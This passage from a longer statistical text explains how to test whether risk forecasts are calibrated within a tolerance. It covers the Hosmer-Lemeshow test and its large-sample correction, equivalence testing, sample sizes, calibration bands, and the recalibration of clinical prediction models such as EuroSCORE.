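The best-known test of this kind is the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which dates from 1980. The analyst sorts the cases by forecast, divides them into groups (usually ten) and computes

Σ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / (nₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)).

Here Oₖ is the number of events in group k, Eₖ is the number the forecasts imply, nₖ is the number of cases and p̄ₖ is their average forecast. If the model is calibrated, each group adds about 1 to the total on average, and on a validation sample the total roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. In the rain table, where the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the five groups add up to 2.69, which gives a p-value of 0.75, so the test correctly finds no evidence of miscalibration.

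Many worse forecasters would pass too. With a single group, the test compares one forecast with one observed frequency, and its behaviour is easy to calculate. Suppose the forecast is 30% for every case. This is how often it fails:

| True frequency | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5% | 5% | 6% | 19% | 93% |
| 35% | 20% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

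If the tolerance is two percentage points, the forecast should pass in the first row, where it is half a point off, and fail in the second, where it is five points off. But the test passes the five-point error 80% of the time with 100 cases and almost always fails the half-point error with 100,000. The Basel green zone can also pass a poorly calibrated forecast when the sample is small.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that a validation study of 100 patients gives a very imprecise estimate of calibration. They took a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that its forecasts were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, with about 43 events per study. The true calibration curve was the diagonal, but the estimated curves varied widely. At forecasts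 below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%, and at a forecast of 90% it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A test that rarely rejects a calibrated model has to accept curves like these, so it also accepts many curves from badly calibrated models.

In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) used records of 3.9 million American births from 2017 to fit three models that predict low birth weight, keeping back a million births for validation. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected all three models with p-values of practically zero. One of the models was very accurate where most of its forecasts lay, but the p-values did not distinguish it from the other two.

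It is easy to estimate how many forecasts a calibration test needs before it rejects a forecast with a small fault. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers normally distributed forecasts of a quantity whose true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by a small fraction e. With n forecasts, the test statistic is about e√(2n) standard errors from zero. It reaches the usual cutoff of 1.96 at about 2,100 forecasts if e is 3%, and at about 1.9 million if e is 0.1%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also warns that with enough data, rejection is inevitable for real datasets.

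Researchers who want their model to pass have an incentive to use a weak test. Yang and Yang (2025), in *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, call this reverse p-hacking, whether or not it is deliberate. They searched for published models that had passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and obtained usable data for nine, from seven papers. They fitted larger models to the same data and showed that the test often missed useful information that a published model had left out. This is only indirect evidence about calibration, because a model that omits a useful predictor can still be calibrated, as the base-rate forecast is. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, stress that checking whether a model needs more terms differs from checking moderate calibration.

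Sadatsafavi and Petkau also say the test has fallen out of favour because its result depends on the arbitrary number of groups and doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Their alternative needs no groups. It uses the running total of outcome minus forecast, which is also used to estimate cutoff calibration error. For a calibrated model, this total behaves like a random walk. The final total tests whether the forecasts are right on average. The largest departure from a steady path to that total tests for any other miscalibration, and the two p-values can be combined because they are nearly independent. In simulations the test behaved as intended with about 250 cases or more. Chatterjee and Barber derive two more tests from rankECE that also avoid arbitrary groups, but the null hypothesis is still exact calibration, so these tests too will reject good models in large samples.

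### The correction for large samples

Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, corrected the test that Lemeshow had helped to invent. Miscalibration raises the expected value of the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic by an amount λ that grows in proportion to the sample size n. They therefore measure it by

ε = √(λ/n),

which doesn't depend on n. Roughly, ε is the root-mean-square gap between forecast and true frequency across the groups, after dividing each gap by √(p(1 − p)). The corrected test fails a model only if the data show that ε is above a limit ε₀.

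The user can choose ε₀. The software's documentation, *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples*, gives a default, which is the ε of a model that would just fail the original Hosmer-Lemeshow test with a million cases. For ten groups and a validation sample, this is about 0.0029. At a forecast of 30%, that corresponds to an error of 0.13 percentage points, which is much stricter than most decisions require. A tolerance of two percentage points at the same forecast corresponds to an ε₀ of 0.044.

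The correction solves only the large-sample problem. With 1,000 cases, the default limit allows an increase of just 0.008 in the expected statistic, so the corrected test is almost identical to the old one. With a more generous limit, it passes even more models. Nattino and colleagues also provide a confidence interval for ε, which is more useful in a small sample because its upper end shows how bad the model might be.

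Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, extended both tests to outcomes with three to five ordered categories, such as a pain scale, and simulated models with slight faults. With a million cases, the old test rejected between 52% and 72% of the models at the 5% level. The corrected test rejected none at any sample size from 25,000 up. That result is probably an error, because at 25,000 cases the two tests should almost coincide, and the old one rejected about 3% of the models. The published formula uses ε₀n where the definition of ε implies ε₀²n, which at 25,000 cases makes the allowance more than 80 instead of about 0.3. This would explain the absence of rejections.

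### Three null hypotheses

A test of calibration can start from any of three assumptions about the model:

| Null hypothesis | Result with too few cases | Result with very many cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model is exactly calibrated | Most models pass | Almost every model fails |
| Its error is within the tolerance | Most models pass | Models within the tolerance pass and others fail |
| Its error is outside the tolerance | Almost no model passes | Models within the tolerance pass and others fail |

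A significance test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting its null hypothesis, usually to 5%, but not the chance of wrongly failing to reject it. If the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, an acceptable model has at most a 5% chance of failing, but an unacceptable one may have an 80% chance of passing. Only a null hypothesis that the error is outside the tolerance puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to use the model, because a model outside the tolerance then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

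It makes sense to place the burden of proof elsewhere when mistakes have different consequences. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes tests for auditors who check whether a model treats groups of people too differently. To certify a violation, the auditor first assumes that the disparity is within the tolerance, which protects the model's owner from a false accusation. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a risk model isn't accusing anyone, and its patients are the ones harmed if a bad model passes.

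Statisticians call a test that reverses the burden of proof an equivalence test. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes the null hypothesis of an equivalence test as a difference of at least some margin, whereas the classic test assumes no difference. The simplest version, which Donald Schuirmann published in 1987, uses two one-sided tests. One must reject that the true frequency is too far above the forecast, and the other that it is too far below. If each test has a 5% error rate, the model passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap between them, which leaves out 5% on each side, lies entirely inside the tolerance.

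The same interval allows a third verdict, that the test is inconclusive. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares the success rates of robot-control policies, uses a margin of three percentage points. It treats two policies as equivalent if the whole interval is inside the margin and as different if the whole interval is outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For calibration, an inconclusive result means that the validation sample was too small to show whether the model meets the tolerance.

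### A tolerance band and its burden of proof

Valentin's proposal for safety-critical systems shows how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. The forecasts are distributions for a quantity such as temperature, and the analyst checks their coverage at every level from 0 to 100%. Intervals that are too wide are harmless in this setting, so only a shortfall in coverage counts against the model. If N independent forecasts are calibrated, then with 95% probability the observed coverage is nowhere more than

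c = √(ln(20)/(2N))

below the nominal level. For 365 forecasts, c is 0.064. To allow for small faults, Valentin subtracts a tolerance as well. The model passes if, at every level, the observed coverage is at least the nominal level minus c minus the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.03, a model can therefore fall about 9 points short in the sample and still pass. For example, its 90% intervals might have contained only 81% of the outcomes. If their true coverage were 84%, 6 points short and so twice the permitted shortfall, the check at the 90% level would still pass the model 96% of the time.

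Valentin calls the rule "a one-sided equivalence test", but its null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, meaning that its true coverage falls short of nominal by no more than the tolerance. The 5% therefore limits the chance of rejecting an acceptable model, whereas an equivalence test limits the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. To get an equivalence test, the analyst adds the margin for chance, c, instead of subtracting it, and so requires the observed coverage to be at least the nominal level plus c minus the tolerance.

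The reversed rule is much harder to pass. Even if observed coverage equals nominal coverage at every level, the model passes only when c is no larger than the tolerance, which takes about 1,660 forecasts for a tolerance of 0.03. In Valentin's example, 365 daily temperature forecasts from one weather station pass the original rule with a tolerance of 0.02. Passing the reversed rule at that tolerance would take at least 3,700 forecasts, so the original pass is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

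Much of the number comes from checking every level at once. An analyst can instead test a few levels separately with the binomial distribution. When the null hypothesis is that the model is calibrated, running several tests gives a good model several chances to be rejected. Valentin notes that ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so such tests need a stricter cutoff. No correction is needed when the null hypothesis is that the model is outside the tolerance and the model has to pass at every level. A model that is outside the tolerance at any level has at most a 5% chance of passing the test there, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

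Here is what separate tests save with a tolerance of 0.03 and the burden reversed:

| Levels checked | Forecasts needed if observed coverage equals nominal | Forecasts needed for a calibrated model to pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 340 | 720 |
| 50% only | 750 | 1,700 |
| Every level, with the band | 1,660 | 5,000 |

The 50% level needs more forecasts than the 90% level because coverage varies most by chance near one half. An analyst who tests several levels including 50% can therefore pass with about 750 forecasts, less than half the number the band requires, if the observed coverage exactly equals the nominal coverage. An engineer who will use only the 90% intervals can test that level alone, provided they choose it before seeing the data.

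### How many cases it takes

For a yes-or-no event, the simplest case is again one group with one forecast. Suppose the forecast is 30% and exactly right. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed frequency, and it has to fit inside the tolerance δ. The observed frequency must therefore be within δ minus 1.645 standard errors of the forecast. It stays within 1.28 standard errors 80% of the time, so for an 80% chance of passing (statisticians call this 80% power), δ has to be 2.93 standard errors. This gives

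n = 8.56 × p(1 − p)/δ².

| True frequency | Tolerance | Cases in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 points | 720 |
| 30% | 2 points | 4,500 |
| 30% | 1 point | 18,000 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,930 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 21,200 |

These numbers are for a perfect forecast, which has the most room for chance errors. If the forecast is one point off and the tolerance is two, an 80% chance of passing takes about 13,000 cases instead of 4,500. Testing several groups also makes it harder for a good model to pass. If each of three groups has an 80% chance of passing, all three pass only 51% of the time. Raising the chance that all three pass to 80% takes about 39% more cases in every group.

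Medical researchers have traditionally chosen the size of a validation sample by rules of thumb, which require at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate a calibration slope, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues object that the right number also depends on how widely the forecasts are spread. They recommend calculating it from the expected event rate, the distribution of the forecasts and the confidence interval width the researcher wants for each measure.

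The sample size calculation for the covid-19 model assumed an event rate of 43% and good calibration. A confidence interval 0.22 wide for the observed-to-expected ratio required 423 patients. An interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would have the event. The study has to meet every target, so the largest number applies. If the new patients were more alike than the earlier ones, the forecasts would be less spread out, and estimating the slope this precisely would require an even larger sample.

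Riley and colleagues then advise simulating 100 or 200 studies of the planned size, with the model assumed to be calibrated, and drawing all the calibration curves on one plot. If they vary too much near the decision threshold, the study is too small. For the covid-19 model, the spread between curves over most of the range was:

| Patients | Events | Spread of observed risk at a given forecast |
|---|---|---|
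| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

They consider 949 patients a sensible compromise, since more than doubling the sample narrows the spread only slightly. That is reasonable for describing a model's performance, but proving that the model meets a tolerance takes more patients. An interval 0.3 wide extends 0.15 on each side, so even an estimated slope of exactly 1 wouldn't show that the true slope is between 0.9 and 1.1. By the same reasoning as for one group, the standard error must be 0.034 to give an 80% chance of showing that the slope is in that range, which takes about 4,800 patients for the covid-19 model.

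### The smallest tolerance the data support

An analyst with a fixed dataset can calculate the smallest tolerance that the model would have passed. For a single group, this is the size of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports this number for a null result about language models. With more than 11,000 paired trials, an ordinary test would have detected an effect far too small to matter, so the upper bound on the effect's size was more useful.

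In the rain table, it rained on 75% of the 40 days with a 70% forecast. The smallest tolerance those 40 days support is 16 percentage points. For the 150 days with a 10% forecast, it is about 6 points. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but a year of forecasts is far too few to show this to within two points. The smallest supported tolerance is useful to readers whose tolerances differ, but it can't replace a tolerance chosen in advance, because any model passes if the tolerance is set wide enough afterwards.

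Ostrovski (2026), in *Testing equivalence to binary generalized linear models with application to logistic regression*, applied an equivalence test to two logistic regressions with only categorical predictors. One predicts survival among 2,201 people on the Titanic from class and sex, which makes eight groups. The test measures the distance between the true frequencies and the closest logistic regression. Ostrovski set the tolerance so that a correct model would pass 90% of the time, which meant a root-mean-square gap of about 4.6 points across the eight groups. The Titanic model failed because the smallest tolerance the data supported was about 6.4 points. A model of contraceptive use among 1,607 women in Fiji also failed.

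Ostrovski's test failed to prove that the Titanic model's error is small. That doesn't prove the error is large, so the test doesn't quite support Ostrovski's conclusion that the model is not appropriate for the data. Ostrovski also based the tolerance on sampling variation, as the Basel Committee did for its zones, rather than on a decision.

### Bands for the whole calibration curve

Tests that group forecasts can miss errors that cancel inside a group. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid grouping by computing a confidence band that contains the whole calibration curve with at least 95% probability. They assume only that the true frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises.

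This assumption lets neighbouring cases provide information about each other. For example, suppose the event occurred in 40 of 500 consecutive cases, sorted by forecast. None of the 500 has a lower true frequency than the case with the lowest forecast. An upper confidence limit calculated from these 40 events in 500 cases therefore applies to that case and to every case with a lower forecast. By the same argument, the lower confidence limit applies to the case with the highest forecast in the run and to every case with a higher one. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute these limits for every possible run of consecutive cases, using a stricter confidence level to allow for the number of runs, and keep the tightest limits at each forecast.

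The analyst can compare the band with a strip that extends above and below the diagonal by the tolerance. The model passes if the whole band lies inside the strip, and fails if the band lies entirely outside the strip at any forecast value. Otherwise, the data are insufficient to decide.

For the best of the three birth-weight models, the band contained the diagonal at every forecast. At a forecast of 5%, the band ran from 4.6% to 6.7%, so the model meets a tolerance of two points there, although the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected the model. Even with a million births, the band can't confirm a tolerance of one point at that forecast, because it has to contain the calibration curve at every forecast at once without assuming that the curve is smooth. The bands for the other two models showed that one was miscalibrated at very low forecasts and above 20%, and the other below 10%.

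Dimitriadis and colleagues say the bands need at least 5,000 cases to be reasonably narrow. The bands are narrowest near 0 and 1, which helps with rare events. Their 95% guarantee assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. When this held in the paper's simulations, the bands contained the true curve more than 99.8% of the time, so they are wider than the guarantee requires. Large violations of the assumption make the upper and lower limits cross, which reveals the problem, as happened with one of the birth-weight models.

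*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the method to counts and amounts, such as the number of claims an insured driver makes. It also gives an equivalence test whose null hypothesis is that the forecast is outside the tolerance for almost every case. The test rejects this hypothesis if the band fits inside the tolerance for some range of cases, so a model can pass by being accurate for a small group of drivers even if it is badly wrong for the rest. Showing that the model meets the tolerance throughout requires a band that fits inside the tolerance at every forecast.

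### When outcomes depend on each other

All of these sample sizes assume independent outcomes. Patients in the same hospital share doctors, equipment and local habits, so if the forecasts are too low for one of them, they are probably too low for others. If each hospital contributes m patients and the errors of two patients in the same hospital have correlation ρ, then n patients provide about as much information as

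n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 5,000 patients come from ten hospitals, 500 from each, and ρ is only 0.01. The effective sample size is 835. For a forecast of 30%, the smallest tolerance that a perfect model would have an 80% chance of meeting rises from 1.9 to 4.6 points. More patients from the same hospitals would help very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1,000. The study needs more hospitals.

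In a daily series, the errors on successive days may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.3 and it decays geometrically as the days get further apart, 365 days give about as much information as 197 independent ones, and Valentin's margin should be roughly 0.087 instead of 0.064. If tomorrow's forecast makes full use of everything known today, its errors are uncorrelated from day to day, even though wet days tend to follow wet days. But if a forecast for the coming week is issued daily, its errors can be correlated, because one storm can affect seven forecasts in a row.

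Ignoring dependence does the most harm in an equivalence test, where the modeller has to show that the model is good enough. It makes the confidence interval too narrow, so bad models pass more often than the stated 5%. In a test of exact calibration, it makes good models fail too often.

One remedy is the clustered bootstrap, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses for related test items. The analyst repeatedly draws whole hospitals or whole weeks with replacement, recalculates the gap each time, and takes the confidence interval from the variation between draws. With only ten hospitals, even this interval is unreliable. For a robot that estimates its position 500 times in succession, Valentin uses a method for continuous monitoring instead of the ordinary tests, because each estimate shares most of its information with the one before.

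### A procedure with three verdicts

No test can reliably decide, for every model, whether its calibration error is within the tolerance. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) studies tests that must accept a perfectly calibrated model, reject one whose distance from calibration is at least ε, and be right at least two thirds of the time. The paper proves that with n cases, this is impossible when ε is below a constant times 1/√n. A test that must also accept slightly miscalibrated models needs a gap of about that size between the errors it must accept and those it must reject. Inside the gap, the test may accept or reject, but it is more informative to report that the data are insufficient.

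The steps below do this for a model with a tolerance for each group of forecasts:

1. Along with the tolerance, fix the groups and the error rate in advance. Keep the range of forecasts in each group narrow, so that errors can't cancel.
2. Calculate how many cases each group needs for a good model to have at least an 80% chance of passing. Reduce the available sample to its effective size if outcomes depend on each other. If it is too small, the honest result is already "not enough data", and it may be better to postpone the study.
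3. Compute the 90% confidence interval for the gap between observed frequency and average forecast in each group. With enough cases, use a band for the whole curve instead. Don't compare a binned ECE directly with the tolerance, because chance inflates it.
4. Pass the model if every interval lies inside the tolerance.
5. Fail it if any interval lies entirely outside the tolerance. With several groups, use wider intervals for this step, since each group is another chance for a good model to fail.
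6. In all other cases, the verdict is "not enough data". Report the smallest tolerance that each group supports.

Suppose the hospital from the previous sections checks its two-point tolerance for forecasts between 5% and 20%, separately for patients with and without diabetes. These are invented results for 8,000 independent patients:

| Patients | Average forecast | Number | Observed frequency | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict |
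|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes, lower risk | 8% | 4,000 | 8.5% | −0.2 to 1.2 | Pass |
| Without diabetes, higher risk | 15% | 2,500 | 15.4% | −0.8 to 1.6 | Pass |
| With diabetes, lower risk | 8% | 600 | 8.5% | −1.4 to 2.4 | Not enough data |
| With diabetes, higher risk | 15% | 900 | 21.0% | 3.8 to 8.2 | Fail |

The two lower-risk groups have the same observed frequency but different verdicts, because one has 4,000 patients and the other only 600. If the last group's interval is widened to allow for four groups, it starts at 3.0 points, so all of it is still outside the tolerance. A Hosmer-Lemeshow test on all the patients would probably have rejected the model too, but its p-value wouldn't have shown that the forecasts for most patients were good enough.

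If the result is "not enough data", the hospital can collect more cases and test again, but each extra test raises the chance that a bad model passes. If the hospital plans two tests from the start, using a 95% interval in each keeps the total chance of wrongly passing the model at no more than 5%. Until the second test, the staff can monitor all lower-risk patients with diabetes or follow the policy they used before they had the model.

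## Recalibrating, and checking again when conditions change

The hospital's check failed in one group, the higher-risk patients with diabetes, whose average forecast was six points below the observed frequency. With 900 patients, that frequency has a standard error of 1.4 points, so raising the group's forecasts by six points would remove much more error than it adds. For the lower-risk patients with diabetes, the observed frequency was half a point above the forecast, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Adjusting their forecasts would mostly fit chance variation, so the hospital should leave them unchanged for now.

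### Whether to recalibrate at all

Suppose a model forecasts 33% for cases with a true frequency of 30%, so it is three points too high. The modeller replaces the forecast with the observed frequency in a new sample:

| New cases | Error before | Average error after | Chance that the new forecast is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.7 points | 51% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.3% |

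A modeller who recalibrates on 100 cases replaces a steady error of three points with a random error that is larger on average. With about 150 cases, the two errors are the same size on average.

The modeller doesn't know the true bias and may do better to move the forecast only part of the way to the new frequency. If b is the typical size of the bias in past checks, in either direction, and s is the standard error of the new frequency, the best fraction is b²/(b² + s²). For a typical bias of three points, this is 0.30 with 100 cases and 0.90 with 2,000. With 100 cases, moving 30% of the way gives a root-mean-square error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for no change and 4.6 for the full change.

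The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice to measure a model's performance in new data before updating it. Researchers also need other data to check the updated model. Once recalibrated, the model for coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease had an observed-to-expected ratio of exactly 1.00, but the researchers calculated this ratio in the same internal validation patients they had used to estimate the recalibration shift, only 16 of whom had the outcome. The ratio is therefore no evidence that the forecasts would be right for new children.

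### How much of the model to change

The smallest change is to shift the intercept, which moves every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale. A shift that lowers 33% to 30% also lowers 10% to 8.8%. Also changing the slope corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too moderate. A flexible curve, such as a spline or isotonic regression, can correct errors that vary across the range of forecasts. Refitting goes further and estimates every coefficient again.

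Each number the modeller estimates adds random error. For k numbers, n cases and an event frequency p, the root-mean-square error added to the forecasts is roughly

√(k × p(1 − p)/n).

To keep it at two points when the event frequency is 30%, the modeller needs about:

| Change | Numbers estimated | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | 525 | 160 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 1,050 | 315 |
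| Flexible curve | 5, for example | 2,600 | 790 |
| Full refit with 14 coefficients | 15 | 7,900 | 2,400 |

Published sample sizes rise less steadily because they aim at different levels of precision. For the covid-19 deterioration model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives 182 events for the observed-to-expected ratio, less than half the number for the slope. The usual minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a calibration curve is enough to reveal a large fault, but leaves a wide margin of error if the modeller uses the curve to correct forecasts. *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* describes a planned update with 19 candidate predictors, which needs at least 293 events for an expected shrinkage factor of 0.9. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for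 developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, suggest that researchers can instead require a high probability of success, such as a 90% chance that the slope lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is stricter than requiring the right slope on average.

Van Calster and colleagues advise adjusting the intercept first and refitting the model only if the new sample is relatively large. Mishra and colleagues give a way to judge whether a further change is worthwhile for a particular decision. The analyst estimates the highest net benefit any recalibration could achieve. If the current model's net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum, there is little reason to try a more complicated method.

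When one decision threshold matters most, Mishra and colleagues also propose fitting the intercept and slope with more weight on cases near it. This improves calibration near the threshold but uses less of the data. If the average weight is 0.4, 2,000 patients count as roughly 800.

### Studies that compare updating methods

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested these choices on American lung transplants. They fitted a model for death within a year to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009. They then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. One set of updates used only the latest quarter, and another used the latest eight:

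| Method | Brier score, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | Slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. By the formula above, this adds an error of about six percentage points to forecasts that average 13%, while shifting the intercept adds 1.6. The refitted forecasts had a slope of 0.02, so differences between them corresponded to almost no difference in actual risk. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second, which probably explains why shifting the intercept gave most of the benefit.

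Schnellinger and colleagues also used a series of significance tests to choose the update. This closed testing procedure first tests whether a full refit fits the new data better than the original model. With one quarter of data, it led to a refit in 5 of the 12 updates, and the slope was 0.12. A significant result can show that the original model no longer fits, but it doesn't show that new coefficients estimated from 60 deaths will forecast better. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to outcomes with several categories.

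The study probably makes frequent updating look easier than it is. Each outcome takes a year to observe, so in practice a hospital could not use the outcomes of one quarter's patients to make forecasts for the next quarter's.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) simulated 600 datasets for each of several scenarios. The original models were fitted to 10,000 people and updated quarterly. When nothing had changed, every form of updating gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone. When the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year, all the quarterly updates worked about equally well, and the original model became steadily worse. When a new treatment arrived, shifting the intercept corrected only part of the error, because treated and untreated patients needed different forecasts.

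They also updated a model for death from covid-19 with data on a million British patients. Here are the approximate ratios of observed to expected deaths, calculated from the calibration intercepts they report. Each update used data from the preceding three months:

| Test period | No update | Intercept | Refit | Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
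| November 2020 to January 2021 | 1.8 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| February to April 2021 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The Bayesian update combines the previous coefficients with the new data, much as the partial correction above does for a single forecast. The ratio of 24 arose because the intercept was estimated in a quiet autumn, just before the winter wave. The refit and the Bayesian update avoided this error, probably because they included regional infection rates as a new predictor. But in the last period, the original model was the least wrong of the four. Updating relies on each period resembling the one before it, and in an epidemic this can do more harm than keeping the old model.

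Updating a model only when a check finds a fault avoids some unnecessary changes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a covid-19 model that its developers checked after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000. They updated it whenever the integrated calibration index rose above 0.03. Adjusting the intercept alone worked almost as well as adjusting the slope too. The developers tuned the 2,000-patient window and the 0.03 limit on data, so another hospital would need to choose its own.

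### What a pass covers

A passed calibration check applies only to the population and period the validation sample came from. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call a single external validation "only a snapshot", because patients, measurements and treatments differ between places and change over time.

One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed its forecasts through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

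| | Start of period, 2001 | End of period, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, which raised the forecasts, while better care made the operations safer. The C-statistic showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the problem. Even a perfect correction in 2001 would not have lasted. Multiplying every forecast by the ratio of 0.73 would still have given an average of about 5.5% in 2011, twice the actual mortality.

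A successor, EuroSCORE II, was well calibrated in its own validation data. Yet *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* reports that the model consistently overestimated mortality in 103,404 later procedures, with ratios of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95 in successive three-month periods.

With large samples, sampling error is often much smaller than the error from changed conditions. The British and Irish data contained about 32,000 operations a year, so the standard error of a year's mortality was about 0.1 percentage points. By the end, the forecasts were 4.8 points too high. Collecting data on more patients in 2001 would have reduced the standard error but not the 4.8-point error.

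Differences between places can be just as large. Van Calster and colleagues describe a covid-19 model tested on 24 groups of patients with a median size of 283. The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths in a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89, a factor of almost three on either side of its geometric midpoint. In a group of 283 patients where a fifth die, chance alone usually changes the ratio by a factor of less than 1.3.

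At a small hospital, sampling error can be larger than several years of drift. EuroSCORE's error grew by about 0.33 percentage points a year, while one year's mortality rate at a hospital with 200 operations a year and 2.8% mortality has a standard error of 1.2 points.

This comparison also suggests how much old data to use for an update. If a hospital has r cases a year and the error grows steadily by d a year, data from the last T years are out of date by about dT/2 on average. The sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/(rT)). The sum of the squares of these two errors is smallest when

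T = (2p(1 − p)/(rd²))^(1/3).

T is about three years for the small hospital and about six months for all of Great Britain and Ireland. The formula doesn't apply to sudden changes, such as a new treatment, after which the older data may be useless.

Acting on a model's forecasts can change the conditions. If the hospital monitors high-risk patients and prevents some of their complications, the forecasts will look too high. Lowering them could then end monitoring for patients who are safe only because they receive it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. Before recalibrating, the hospital therefore needs to decide whether its forecasts describe the risk with monitoring or without it.

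### Subgroups and multicalibration

A model can pass an overall calibration check while its forecasts for a small group are far outside the tolerance. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and their forecasts are 10 percentage points too low. If everyone else's forecasts are half a point too high, the average forecast is only 0.025 points below the overall frequency.

Five hundred patients are enough to detect a ten-point error, since the standard error at a frequency of 30% is two points. Showing that the group's forecasts are good enough takes more patients. By the earlier calculation, a perfect forecast of 30% needs 4,500 cases for an 80% chance of passing a two-point tolerance. If the group makes up 5% of patients, the whole sample must contain 90,000.

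For forecasts of quantities, Valentin recommends also grouping cases by their predicted uncertainty. Intervals can have the right coverage overall even if they are too narrow when predicted uncertainty is low and too wide when it is high. The errors are then most dangerous in the low-uncertainty cases, where users trust the forecast most.

If the groups don't overlap, a modeller can recalibrate each one separately. But a woman with diabetes belongs both to the group of women and to the group of people with diabetes, and separate corrections would give her two forecasts. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a single set of forecasts that is approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list:

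E[Y | f(X), X in G] ≈ f(X) for every group G.

The usual method is to find a group and a range of forecasts where the average gap is too large, shift those forecasts by the gap, and repeat. Correcting one group can widen the gap in another, but each correction reduces the expected squared error, so the process eventually ends.

The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. Suppose the list contains 100 groups and the modeller wants every gap in ten bins to be within five points, with 90% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 2,000 cases in each bin of each group, compared with 1,060 per bin without groups. If the smallest group is 5% of the population and its forecasts are spread evenly over the bins, the total is about 400,000 cases, compared with 10,600 for calibration overall. Increasing the list to 10,000 groups of at least that size would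 raise the total by less than half.

These numbers are for checking finished forecasts. A method that repeatedly uses the same data to make corrections needs more cases or an additional safeguard against overfitting. Multicalibration does not protect a group that is not on the list, unless that group is a combination of listed groups.

### Monitoring with e-values

A model needs repeated checks because conditions change, but repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. If a hospital tests a perfectly calibrated model on each month's new patients at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the accumulated data each month instead lowers the chance to about 20% in the first year, but a false alarm is still certain if the tests continue indefinitely.

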